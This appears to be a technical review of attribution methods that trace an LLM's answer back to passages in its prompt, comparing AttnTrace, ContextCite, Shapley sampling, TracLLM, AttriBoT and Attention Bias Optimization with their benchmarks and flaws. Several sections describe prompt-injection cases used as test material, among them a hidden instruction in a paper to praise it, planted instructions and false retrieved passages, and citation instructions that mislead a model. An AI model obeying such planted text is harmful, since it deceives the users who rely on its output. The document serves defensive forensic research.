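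The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks also differ in other ways. AttnTrace's precision is slightly lower on NarrativeQA, which has the longest contexts (18,400 words on average). It is 0.96 there, compared with 0.99 on MuSiQue and on a set of meeting transcripts of about 10,600 words.

In one demonstration, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. Within 36 seconds, AttnTrace ranked the segment containing the instruction first. It used the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B because those of GPT-4o-mini are not public. Such a result identifies a suspicious passage, but it isn't direct evidence of what happened inside GPT-4o-mini.

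### Single heads that locate the source

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, departed furthest from averaging by using a single attention head. They studied questions whose answers the model copies from a document. To keep the model from answering from memory, they altered facts in the documents. For example, one passage says that Netflix, rather than Apple, bought the music service Beats Music.

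They then replaced a head's output with its output for a corrupted prompt and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Replacing the outputs of about ten heads together reduced the average probability to below 5%. Disabling the components the experiment identified in Llama-3-8B also lowered the model's accuracy on NQ-Swap, another set of questions with altered facts, from 84% to 12%.

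Some of these heads spread their attention widely, but a few concentrate it on the answer in the document. The researchers' method, AttnAttrib, takes the most concentrated head and, for each answer token, picks the sentence where that head's attention weight is highest. Once the head is known, the method needs no further runs. AttnAttrib generally found the source more accurately than using gradients or asking the model to name it. In Llama-3-8B, one suitable head also attends to the first token, but this attention sink doesn't affect how sentences within the document are ranked.

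As contexts grew longer, accuracy stayed stable for Llama-3-8B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-70B but declined for Vicuna, which supports only 2,048 tokens. The softmax calculation would predict a stable ranking as long as no distractor's logit overtakes the answer's. However, the method depends on the model copying words from the document. On comparison questions that the model could answer only with "yes" or "no", the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.14. The score rose to 0.48 when the model had to include supporting words from the document.

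### Token distribution dynamics

Token distribution dynamics (TDD) uses no attention weights, only the token probabilities that it reads from the model's internal vector at each position. In its simplest form, the score of token i is the change in the probability of the answer y,

s_i = p_i(y) − p_{i−1}(y)

so TDD, unlike averaged attention, produces different maps for "cat" and "dog". The difficulty is that the vectors inside the needle serve to predict the needle's next word, not the answer to a question that comes later. If the probability of "Yin" rises only at "Your answer is:", this version gives most of the score to those words. Other versions work backwards from the end of the prompt or combine both directions.

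### Attention or averaging

The weakness of attention-based methods appears to come mostly from averaging. On Phi-3.5-mini, the same attention weights predicted the effects of removing text poorly when averaged but well when combined with learned coefficients. AttnTrace combines heads the same way as averaged attention but performed better, which shows that averaging over a passage's tokens and over competing passages also reduces accuracy. The single heads studied by Basu and colleagues remained accurate in long contexts, where averaging over all heads would have obscured their signal.

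Better averaging can't supply information that the attention weights don't contain. Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in a document with a dash, so the passage no longer named the company that bought Beats Music. The model answered "Apple" from memory, but the head that normally locates the source still attended strongly to the dash. A map from that head would wrongly highlight the dash as the source of "Apple".

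The head's contribution was still present in the model, but other components outweighed it. When the researchers amplified the attention to the dash in the most important layers, the model answered with the document's token for 92% of the questions. The attention weight shows that information was available to the model at that position. Testing whether the answer depended on that information requires changing the prompt or the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

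## Perturbation-based methods

Perturbation-based methods alter the prompt, or restrict the model's access to part of it, and measure how the probability of the answer changes. They differ mainly in which altered prompts they run, which determines how much compute they need and which kinds of evidence they can miss.

### From altered prompts to scores

Let v(S) be the probability of the original answer when the model sees the question and only the units in a set S. Leave-one-out starts from the full set N and removes one unit at a time:

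s_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes n + 1 model runs for n units. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) subtracts log probabilities instead, so a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.09 gets the same score as a fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

Single-text scoring works the other way round. The model sees the question and one unit, without the rest of the context:

s_i = v({i})

This takes n runs, but each prompt is short.

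The Shapley value also covers the cases in between. Starting with no units, researchers add them one by one in a random order and credit each unit with the change in v when it is added. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Ten units have 3.6 million orders, so researchers usually average over a few random ones, called permutations. This form of Monte Carlo sampling takes about e × n runs for e permutations. *TokenSHAP* (2024) applies the Shapley value to single tokens and claims better agreement than earlier methods with both human judgments and the model's behaviour, though only agreement with the model's behaviour concerns faithfulness.

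*ContextCite* (2024) fits a linear model to the results of random removals. The method removes many random selections of units, converts the answer's probability p in each run to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and finds the weights w that minimize

Σ_j (logit_j − b − Σ_i w_i z_ij)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

where z_ij is 1 if run j included unit i and 0 if it did not, and b is a constant. The weight w_i is the score of unit i. The penalty λ pushes most weights to exactly zero. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain, this allows the method to work with fewer runs than units, because an answer usually depends on only a few units. (AT2, their attention-based method, learns from removals once and then needs none for a new prompt.)

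*AtMan* (2023) leaves the text intact. It scales down the attention to one token throughout the model and measures how much worse the model predicts the answer. The other tokens keep their positions and take up the attention weight that the suppressed token loses. In its basic form, AtMan is a leave-one-out method that suppresses each token instead of deleting it. It saves memory because it needs no backward pass, but it needs a separate run for every token it scores. In Zhang and colleagues' needle test, AtMan and TokenSHAP both had higher Hit Ratios than the two gradient methods.

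### Redundant and complementary texts

Suppose the password sentence occurs twice in a prompt and either copy is enough for the model to produce the answer. When leave-one-out removes one copy, the other is still there and the answer stays the same, so both copies get a score of zero.

Single-text scoring, by contrast, fails when the model needs several texts together to answer. *TracLLM* gives the example of a model asked whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob, and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither is enough alone, so both get a score of zero.

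The table treats v as 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it does not.

| | Either text suffices | Both texts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v with no text, one text, both texts | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Single-text scores | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

All the credit goes to whichever copy comes first in the order in the password example, and to whichever text comes last in the heights example. Each text is first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so its average credit is ½ in both examples.

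The Shapley value gives credit to two texts both when either one is enough for the answer and when both are needed. But it can score them ½ and ½ in both cases, so a user can't tell from the scores whether deleting one text would change the answer. Leave-one-out and single-text scores together would distinguish the two cases. A text with a high single-text score and a leave-one-out score of zero probably has a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt.

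A linear model also gives ½ and ½ in both cases if it is fitted to the probability without a penalty and each text is removed half the time. With more copies, its weights differ from the Shapley values. If there are m copies and any one is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/m. Its weight in the linear model is 1/2^(m−1), because a copy changes the probability only when all the others are missing. With five copies, the Shapley value is 0.2 and the weight is about 0.06.

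The needle occurs once in Zhang and colleagues' prompts, so redundancy can't explain AtMan's errors there. But real documents often contain repeated information. The same figure may appear in a report's summary, a table and the conclusion, and a longer document has more room for such repetition.

### What changes as prompts grow

If a prompt doubles in length and the units stay the same size, leave-one-out needs about four times as much compute, because it needs twice as many runs and each run processes twice as much text. The Shapley value with a fixed number of permutations also needs about four times as much. ContextCite with a fixed number of runs needs only about twice as much. Single-text scoring also needs about twice as much, because its individual prompts don't get longer.

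Timings in *TracLLM* roughly follow this pattern. On a set of documents averaging 1.6 times the length of another set, leave-one-out took 2.4 times as long, ContextCite 1.6 times and single-text scoring 1.3 times.

Scoring individual tokens takes especially heavy computation. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, leave-one-out requires 10,001 runs and processes about 100 million tokens. A single Shapley permutation processes about half as many, since its partial prompts average half the length of the full prompt.

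With a fixed number of runs, scores are also noisier for longer prompts. Suppose a method makes m runs, includes each unit in half of them, and scores a unit by the difference between the average output with it and without it. If each of n units shifts the output up or down by a small amount τ, the presence or absence of the other units gives each score a standard error of about τ√(n/m). With 500 runs, this is 0.45τ for 100 units and 1.4τ for 1,000. ContextCite's regression reduces the noise by accounting for the other units, but when there are more units than runs, it relies on most units having almost no effect.

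This could also affect the needle test. If TokenSHAP used the same number of samples at every length, its maps would have been noisier for longer prompts even if the true Shapley values stayed concentrated on the needle. Part of the decline in its Hit Ratio would then be due to the sampling budget.

Removing text also produces prompts unlike those in the model's training data, and the size of the removed units strongly affects how unlike they are. If each token has a 50% chance of removal, a 17-token needle survives whole in one run out of 131,072, and nearly all the other runs contain only fragments of it. If the whole passage is one unit, the needle survives whole in half the runs. Leave-one-out with sentences or passages disturbs a long prompt least because nearly all of the text remains, whereas the early steps of a Shapley permutation leave almost none of it.

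*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2026) discusses the same difficulty for tests that judge saliency maps by removing features. One solution is to retrain the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar, but an earlier study that did so found many popular methods no better than random. Cai and colleagues attribute much of this result to features with negative scores. These stay in the input when researchers remove the highest-scoring features, and the retrained model can learn from them.

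The paper illustrates the problem with a picture of a kite and proposes keeping the highest-scoring features and retraining on those. Retraining is hardly practical for checking individual heat maps of an LLM's prompts, and it would also test a different model from the one that produced the answer.

### The TracLLM comparison

*TracLLM* (USENIX Security 2025) compares perturbation methods on much longer prompts than Zhang and colleagues used. As in the AttnTrace comparison, the researchers planted five copies of an instruction in each document and measured precision on the five passages that each method returned. They used 100 documents from each of three datasets, split into 100-word passages. The average document length was 10,614 words for meeting transcripts (QMSum), 11,214 for collections of Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue) and 18,409 for stories (NarrativeQA).

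The second experiment used questions from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five false passages among the 50 retrieved. The table gives precision for both experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, and the average time per answer on MuSiQue. The chance levels were calculated for this report from the published precision and recall.

| Method | MuSiQue | QMSum | NarrativeQA | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds (MuSiQue) |
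|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 permutations | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 permutations | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 411 |
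| Single text | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 404 |

(The smaller Shapley budget was five permutations for the long documents and ten for the retrieved passages.)

Leave-one-out does badly largely because the instruction is repeated. When it removes one copy, four remain, and the model still gives the wrong answer. The method does much better on ordinary text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a text that each method ranked highest and measured how far the output changed. For questions put to Llama-3-8B with paragraph-long contexts, leave-one-out scored 54.9, against 57.0 for the best method and 38.5 for an existing Shapley tool. That measure suits leave-one-out, which also works by removing text, but the result shows that the method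 isn't generally poor.

Repetition also helps explain the Shapley value results. Suppose any copy of the instruction is enough to produce the wrong answer. Then only the copy that comes first in each permutation gets credit. With five permutations, an average of 67% of the five copies come first at least once and so score above zero. With 20 permutations, 99% do. The measured precision on MuSiQue was 0.68 with five permutations and 0.95 with 20. Precision on QMSum was somewhat higher with five permutations, so this calculation is incomplete, but it suggests that most of the errors came from using too few permutations. The same errors would occur in a much shorter document.

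Similarly, if ContextCite removes each passage with probability 1/2, all five copies are missing in one run out of 32, or about 16 of the 500 runs. We learn little about the planted text from the other runs, because the model can still read at least one copy. With ContextCite's default of 64 runs, only about two would lack all five.

Single-text scoring is as precise as TracLLM on MuSiQue and takes about a hundredth of the time. The experiment suits single-text scoring unusually well because each planted instruction works on its own. When the researchers planted only one copy of the instruction in each document, single-text scoring found 84% of the planted passages and TracLLM found 93%. For false information among retrieved passages, the figures were 78% and 92%.

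They also tested GPT-4o-mini with planted pairs of texts that produced the wrong answer only together. As in the example of Alice and Charlie, scoring either text alone does not show its importance. In the long documents, single-text scoring found 14% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 95%. Among the retrieved passages, single-text scoring found 36% and TracLLM found 91%.

The gradient method adds up the gradient norms of all tokens in a passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, it performs near chance on the long documents and on two of the three sets of retrieved passages. The researchers suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the method reached a precision of 0.32 to 0.42 with GLM-4-9B on the same three sets of long documents. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal. Redundancy may also contribute, since a small change to one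 of five copies has little effect while the other four remain.

Asking the model to name its own sources worked poorly for Llama-3.1-8B on the long documents, with a precision of 0.21 to 0.25. GPT-4o reached 0.63 to 0.83, but this fell to 0.44 to 0.57 when the planted text also included citation instructions. An attacker can't mislead a removal test simply by telling the model what to cite.

The answer key also passed a check that the needle test lacks. In versions with three planted copies, the researchers deleted the five passages that TracLLM returned and ran the model again. The rate of planted wrong answers fell from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA. The five passages together therefore influenced the answer, but this doesn't prove that each one did.

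TracLLM also did well in a needle test. The needle appeared three times in contexts of length 10,000 (the paper doesn't specify words or tokens). The method found 96% of the passages that contained it. Precision was 0.63, close to the maximum when a method must return five passages and only about three are relevant. Deleting the returned passages reduced the model's accuracy from 76% to zero.

The researchers varied the number of planted texts, the size of the units and the model, but they did not measure how accuracy changes with document length. Only the comparison of computing requirements varies the length, using contexts of 10,000 to 40,000 words and a single context-answer pair. Among the three main datasets, only the gradient and the Shapley value with 20 permutations have lower precision on the longest documents than on MuSiQue, and both differences are tiny. The documents also differ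 in type, so this is only weak evidence that length does not reduce precision. The results do show that several perturbation methods can find planted passages in documents of 18,000 words.

### Searching in groups

TracLLM reduces the cost of the Shapley value by discarding large parts of the document early. Suppose a document has 112 passages and the user wants the top five. The search proceeds as follows:

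1. Halve the document repeatedly until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of 14 passages.
2. Treat each group as one unit, score all the groups, and keep the best five.
3. Split each remaining group in half and score the halves, without the discarded text.
4. Repeat until only five single passages remain.

The groups shrink from 14 passages to seven, then to three or four, and so on. With one permutation at each stage, the method needs fewer than 50 runs, compared with 112 for the ordinary Shapley value, and the later runs are short. The ordinary method processes roughly n / (4K) times as many tokens, where n is the number of passages and K is the number to return. For 40,000 words, or 400 passages, this estimate gives a factor of 20, and the researchers measured 18.

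They also prove that the search keeps every relevant passage if the output depends on a fixed set of at most K passages, and either any one of them is sufficient or all of them are necessary and together sufficient. A group without a relevant passage then never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. Every group with a relevant passage has a positive value, and there are at most K such groups, so the search keeps them all.

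Real prompts may not meet these conditions. An answer might depend on either one passage or a combination of two others, and irrelevant text usually has some small effect. The proof also assumes exact Shapley values, which the researchers only estimated from 20 permutations. For prompts with more than K relevant passages, they remove the top five and search again until the output changes. With ten planted copies, this took 2.1 searches on average, with a precision of 0.93.

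TracLLM also averages only the largest fifth of each group's credits, which means the four largest from 20 permutations. In the height example, a text gets credit only when the other text is already present, so a plain average would dilute its score. With five false passages among those retrieved for NQ questions, this change raised precision from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. However, it can also give irrelevant groups positive scores. If such a group's credits are random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average of the largest fifth is about 1.4σ. The scores may still rank passages well, but they no longer show what share of the answer each passage explains.

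The other change combines three searches, which use single-text, leave-one-out and Shapley scores. Each passage gets the highest of its three scores, after the leave-one-out score is doubled. This covers both cases in the earlier table. Single-text scoring does well on its own, so it may account for much of TracLLM's precision on planted instructions.

In one demonstration, the researchers used a well-known mistake by Google's AI Overviews, which had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. They gave Llama-3.1-8B all 303 comments from the Reddit discussion behind the answer, and TracLLM ranked the joke about glue first. That ranking is useful for finding the source of the mistake, but the scores describe Llama's behavior, not that of Google's model.

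### Coarser units first

MExGen, a method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also moves from large units to small ones, but its units follow the structure of the text. It scores paragraphs or sentences first, then divides only the highest-scoring ones into sentences, phrases or words. Suppose a prompt has 50 paragraphs of eight sentences each. Scoring all 400 sentences by leave-one-out takes 401 runs. Scoring the paragraphs first takes 51 runs, and scoring the 40 sentences in the five highest-scoring paragraphs takes about 40 more.

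MExGen can score units with leave-one-out or either of two other methods. One is a local version of the Shapley value that considers only nearby units. The other, C-LIME, fits a linear model like ContextCite's but removes only a few units at a time. The altered prompts therefore stay close to the original and should be less unnatural than prompts with half their text missing. The number of runs C-LIME uses grows in proportion to the number of units, at five or ten runs per unit.

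The method also works with models that return only text, by measuring how similar the new output is to the original instead of using probabilities. The two approaches can rank the same units quite differently. The correlation between probability-based and text-based rankings was at most 0.58 on news summaries and at most 0.47 on short question-answering contexts.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought a text-based version explained the model's output better, and 35% preferred the version based on probabilities. The survey is evidence about plausibility, since participants saw only the highlighted text and the summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues themselves recommend using log probabilities when they are available.

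Coarse-to-fine searches can miss relevant sentences when evidence is redundant. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, and the search may discard them before scoring their sentences. If both copies are in one paragraph, removing the paragraph changes the answer but removing either sentence alone does not, so the search finds the right paragraph but not the relevant sentences in it.

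### Caching and smaller models

Liu and colleagues designed AttriBoT to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. Its simplest component is caching. An LLM's key and value vectors depend only on earlier text, so removing the 80th passage doesn't change the vectors for the first 79. AttriBoT can store those vectors and recompute only the ones after the removed passage. In theory, this halves the computation on average, but the measured speedup was 1.6 times rather than 2. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.

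AttriBoT can also score paragraphs first, then score sentences using a prompt that contains only the best paragraphs. For the prompt with 400 sentences, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a speedup of about 7.5 times. They justify this approach by saying that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA questions, the correlation between the paragraph effect and this sum was 0.97. The sum is wrong when a paragraph contains duplicate sentences, because removing either one alone can have no effect.

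Using a smaller model from the same family as a proxy reduces computation the most. The large model generates the answer, and the proxy computes how the probability of that answer changes when a unit is removed. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces computation by a factor of almost nine. The leave-one-out scores of the two models had a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation was still 0.88 with a one-billion-parameter proxy. It is safer to use the proxy to discard most units and then score the rest with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores in the large model.

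Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and their scores were closer to the large model's true leave-one-out scores than those from ContextCite, gradients or attention weights. The comparison favours AttriBoT over ContextCite, which isn't designed to estimate leave-one-out scores. A good approximation also misses the influence of duplicated text, as leave-one-out itself does. A small proxy model can be misleading when it and the large model learned different facts in training. If only the large model learned an answer, the proxy will overstate the influence of the document that contains it.

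*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, once trained, scores a new prompt in a single pass without running the target model. Rezaee and colleagues train one network to score how well prompt and response sentences fit together, then use it to train another that attributes a chosen part of the response to sentences in the prompt. To limit the problem of unnatural prompts, they can also give masked prompts to the target model during training and learn from its new responses. They describe the method as observational rather than causal. It can select a sentence that fits the response but did not influence it.

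### Estimating all leave-one-out scores together

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines how many model calls are needed to estimate every leave-one-out score. Under one assumption about the model, the number depends on the accuracy the user wants, not on the prompt's length.

One approach, somewhat like AtMan, suppresses attention to tokens by an adjustable amount instead of deleting them. Let w_i be 0 if token i is fully active and 1 if it is fully suppressed, and let φ(w) be the output to be explained. A single backward pass gives the slope of φ for every token at w = 0. Extending that slope to w_i = 1 gives a gradient estimate of the effect of suppressing token i, which is wrong if φ curves. Higher-order terms can correct for the curvature, but there are far too many to compute individually. For 10,000 tokens, there are 10,000³,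 or a trillion, third-order terms.

Liaw and colleagues choose random directions, each a mixture of changes to all the tokens, and calculate how the entire gradient changes along each one. Each call therefore gives a noisy estimate of the higher-order terms for all tokens at once. Averaging over calls reduces the noise. The algorithm runs ordinary leave-one-out on the tokens whose estimates seem least certain.

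Getting every score to within about ε, with 99% probability, takes a number of calls proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. This comes to about 215 for ε = 0.01 and 2,600 for ε = 0.001, before multiplying by a constant. The number of calls is the same for 10,000 tokens as for a million, whereas direct leave-one-out needs one run per token. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of call can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives of several orders. With only a few hundred passages to score, direct leave-one-out may take just as little compute.

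The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, a condition called stability. For every positive B, the size of the terms of order r must be at most α(B) / B^r, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The saturated needle from the discussion of gradients violates this condition. The probability of the answer was σ(12x − 4), with x = 1 for the full needle. If we write x as 1 − w and expand around w = 0, the series converges only up to w = 0.72, so it diverges at w = 1, where the needle is completely removed. The log probability has the same problem, but the logit doesn't, because it is linear in x in this example.

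A confident answer that depends on one short text may therefore fall outside the guarantee. The algorithm could still find the text, because it is likely to check tokens with large higher-order terms directly. Liaw and colleagues report that these terms shrink in a way consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, and that their estimates are accurate on a small retrieval task. It is not yet known whether this holds for larger models and prompts of many thousands of tokens, where the savings would matter most.

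## Attention Bias Optimization

Zhang and colleagues propose Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) as a remedy for low Hit Ratios. Like AtMan, ABO changes the model's attention, but it does so for all tokens together. It searches for adjustments that make the answer more probable and uses each token's final adjustment as that token's score.

### Three contradictory passwords

The idea came from a variant of the needle test. Zhang and colleagues planted three needles in the same irrelevant text, giving the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin" in that order, and asked for the password. The model favoured the first. The U-shaped attention that Qiang and colleagues describe could explain why the model preferred "Yin" to "Vin", but it should also have helped "Kin", the needle nearest the question.

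The researchers then added a bias to the attention logits of the tokens in the second needle. As they increased the bias, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and the probability of "Yin" fell, until the answer changed to "Vin".

Adding α to a logit multiplies that token's attention weight by e^α, before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. The published curve covers biases from 1 to 2, which multiply the weight by 2.7 to 7.4. These factors are too large to match the "tiny shifts" mentioned in the paper's conclusion. The 14% figure also can't be the probability without any bias unless the axis shows a multiplier, where 1 would mean no change, but that would contradict the formula printed beside it.

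The experiment shows that attention to a passage can decide which of several competing answers a model gives. However, its controls are limited: it includes no curve for a bias on the third needle or on irrelevant text, and no count of how often the model answered from the first needle when the passwords changed places.

### The algorithm

ABO gives each prompt token i a single bias α_i, which applies in every head and every layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure is as follows:

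1. Give every token a random starting bias.
2. Run the model with the biases added to the attention logits, and compute the loss below.
3. Use a backward pass to find how the loss depends on each bias, and adjust the biases with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm.
4. Repeat until the probability of the answer stops changing, or for at most 50 to 200 steps, depending on the length of the prompt.
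5. Take the learned biases as the scores and scale them to sum to one.

The loss is

L(α) = −log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ_i σ(α_i)

The first term falls as the answer y becomes more probable. The second is a penalty that grows as any bias increases, so a high bias lowers their sum only on a token that helps to produce the answer. Zhang and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 1 and used a learning rate of 0.01.

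They considered adding the model's original attention weights to the learned biases but decided against it, because those weights vary between attention heads and partly reflect sentence structure and position, which would make the signal less clear.

### What a single step measures

For one attention head, calculus shows what the first step responds to. Let ℓ_k be the original logit of token k. With the biases, its attention weight is

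a_k = exp(ℓ_k + α_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j + α_j)

and the head's output is o = Σ_j a_j v_j. Raising α_k increases a_k at the rate a_k(1 − a_k) and lowers every other weight a_j at the rate a_j a_k. The output therefore changes at the rate

∂o/∂α_k = a_k v_k − a_k Σ_j a_j v_j = a_k (v_k − o)

The answer's log probability changes at the rate a_k g · (v_k − o), where g is the gradient of that log probability with respect to o. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same expression for the training loss and uses it to explain how training moves attention towards helpful tokens.

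The first step combines attention with gradients. Unlike averaged attention, the resulting scores take the value vectors into account and depend on which answer the user wants explained. The table uses invented numbers for a head that puts most of its weight on a full stop.

| | Attention weight a | g · v | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yin" | 0.2 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Full stop | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
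| All other tokens | 0.2 | 0 | −0.21 |

Here "Yin" is the only token with a positive value, because its value vector supports the answer more than the head's average output does (g · o is 1.06). Averaged attention would rank the full stop first.

But the formula also has a saturation problem. The term a(v − o) equals a(1 − a)(v − w), where w is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The factor a(1 − a) is largest when the token has half of the head's attention, and at a weight of 0.99 it is only 4% of that maximum. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the needle therefore contributes very little to the needle's score.

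In a full model, the derivative sums such effects over all heads, layers and positions, and one backward pass computes it for every token. The derivative alone would be a saliency method that needs little compute. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for it, so it is unclear how much the remaining steps add.

Adam also divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the first step moves every bias by about 0.01, up or down, regardless of how strong its effect is. Later steps restore some of the difference between strong and weak effects, but the final biases depend heavily on how consistently the gradient pushed each token's bias in one direction.

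### Results

ABO has the highest Hit Ratio for every model and length in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The table compares ABO with AT2 on single-token passwords. As before, the contrasts are calculated from the published Hit Ratios.

| Model and prompt length | ABO Hit Ratio (%) | AT2 Hit Ratio (%) | ABO contrast | AT2 contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1K | 41.75 | 21.15 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
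| LLaMA-2-7B, 4K | 18.83 | 6.62 | 12.1 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, 1K | 45.34 | 20.43 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B, 3K | 27.77 | 14.41 | 15.6 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B, 5K | 18.92 | 10.03 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B, 10K | 15.43 | 5.59 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B, 1K | 38.89 | 21.76 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 14B, 10K | 15.44 | 4.99 | 22.1 | 6.4 |

ABO's improvement is large, but its maps are still mostly wrong by the test's standard. On Mistral at 10,000 tokens, about 85% of the score falls on distractor text. ABO's Hit Ratio falls by two thirds between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, nearly as much as AT2's 73%, so the description "robust to length" fits ABO's contrast better than its Hit Ratio. As with AT2, the rise in contrast could partly come from the system prompt and the question.

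The abstract claims an advantage of 10 to 30% over existing methods. ABO's lead over the best existing method in each test ranges from 6.6 to 25.4 percentage points. ABO handles passwords of several tokens relatively well. At 1,000 tokens on Mistral, its Hit Ratio falls by about a tenth, whereas AT2's falls by a third.

The pruning test gives stronger support because it doesn't depend on shares. When Qwen3-14B is given only the 5% of tokens that ABO ranks highest, it answers 51.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2% when it is given AT2's top 5%. ABO leads by 10 and 14.5 points on the other two models. With half the tokens removed, the two methods are within half a point of each other on all three models, so ABO's advantage appears only under heavy pruning.

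Zhang and colleagues don't say which answer ABO used as its target in this test. If they used the reference answer, ABO would have searched for tokens that lead the model to the answer that counts as correct. The other methods could use the same target, but they don't optimize towards it over many steps.

In shorter prompts, the researchers blanked the tokens to which each method attributed toxic words. The average toxicity of Mistral's continuations fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. They also replaced the top-scoring token of a neutral prompt with the word "negative" or "positive". When ABO chose the token, 89.7% of continuations were negative after the first replacement and 81.5% were positive after the second, compared with 80.2% and 68.3% for TokenSHAP. Both tests suggest that ABO finds effective places to edit a prompt, but they provide little evidence about long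 prompts.

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 50 arithmetic word problems that a model had answered incorrectly because it misread or overlooked a word. They picked the crucial words by hand and raised the model's attention to them, and the model then solved 45 of the problems. The experiment therefore tests whether an attention bias can steer a model, not whether ABO can find the right words.

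Three of the six printed examples also contain errors:

- One question states that a quarter of the jelly beans in a jar are coconut-flavoured and that there are 750 of these. The paper marks the answer 3,000 as wrong and 4,000 as right, but 3,000 is correct for the question as printed.
- An employee earns 600 a month and gets a yearly rise of 10% of her initial salary. After three rises she earns 9,360 a year, but the supposedly corrected answer is 10,541.52.
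- In a question about doorbell rings, the final answer is 605 both before and after the correction.

Some of these may be copying mistakes, but they make the figure of 45 out of 50 harder to trust.

### Could have and did

Zhang and colleagues reason that a token is salient to an output if more attention to the token reliably makes the output more probable. They call the resulting scores "causal by construction". The attention bias is an intervention, so its effect on the probability is causal. But the scores show which tokens could make the output more probable if they received more attention, and these may not be the tokens that produced the output in the unaltered model.

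Suppose a model is asked who bought Beats Music and answers "Apple" from memory, with probability 0.6. The prompt contains a document that mentions Apple's headquarters in passing. Extra attention to that sentence may well raise the probability of "Apple", so ABO would give the sentence a high score even though deleting it might change nothing. ABO could also give a low score to a needle that the answer depends on, because if the needle already holds nearly all the attention in the relevant heads, a higher bias can add little more.

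The needle test can hardly detect the first error, because its distractor text never mentions "Yin" and the only passage that could supply the answer is the one the model used. A better test would add text that supports the answer but that the model doesn't need, then compare ABO's scores with the effects of deleting passages.

Methods that search for the smallest input that preserves an output have a related problem. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call it hindsight bias in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. They trained a small network to judge whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. Their search kept a single 8 and discarded everything else, because that 8 was enough to preserve the answer. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits. ABO doesn't discard tokens, but using it also means inferring what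 the original computation did from what an altered one can do.

De Cao and colleagues also found that optimizing a separate mask for each question produced misleading maps. They instead trained a small network on many examples to predict, from the model's internal vectors, which tokens the model didn't need. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for ABO as future work, mainly to make it faster and more consistent.

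### Starting point and stopping point

The loss has a mathematical weakness that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. Adding the same constant c to every bias multiplies each term in the softmax by e^c, and this factor cancels. The attention weights, and therefore the answer's probability, stay the same, but the penalty changes. For 1,000 tokens with biases of zero and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50. Lowering every bias by 2 reduces it to 11.9 without affecting the model.

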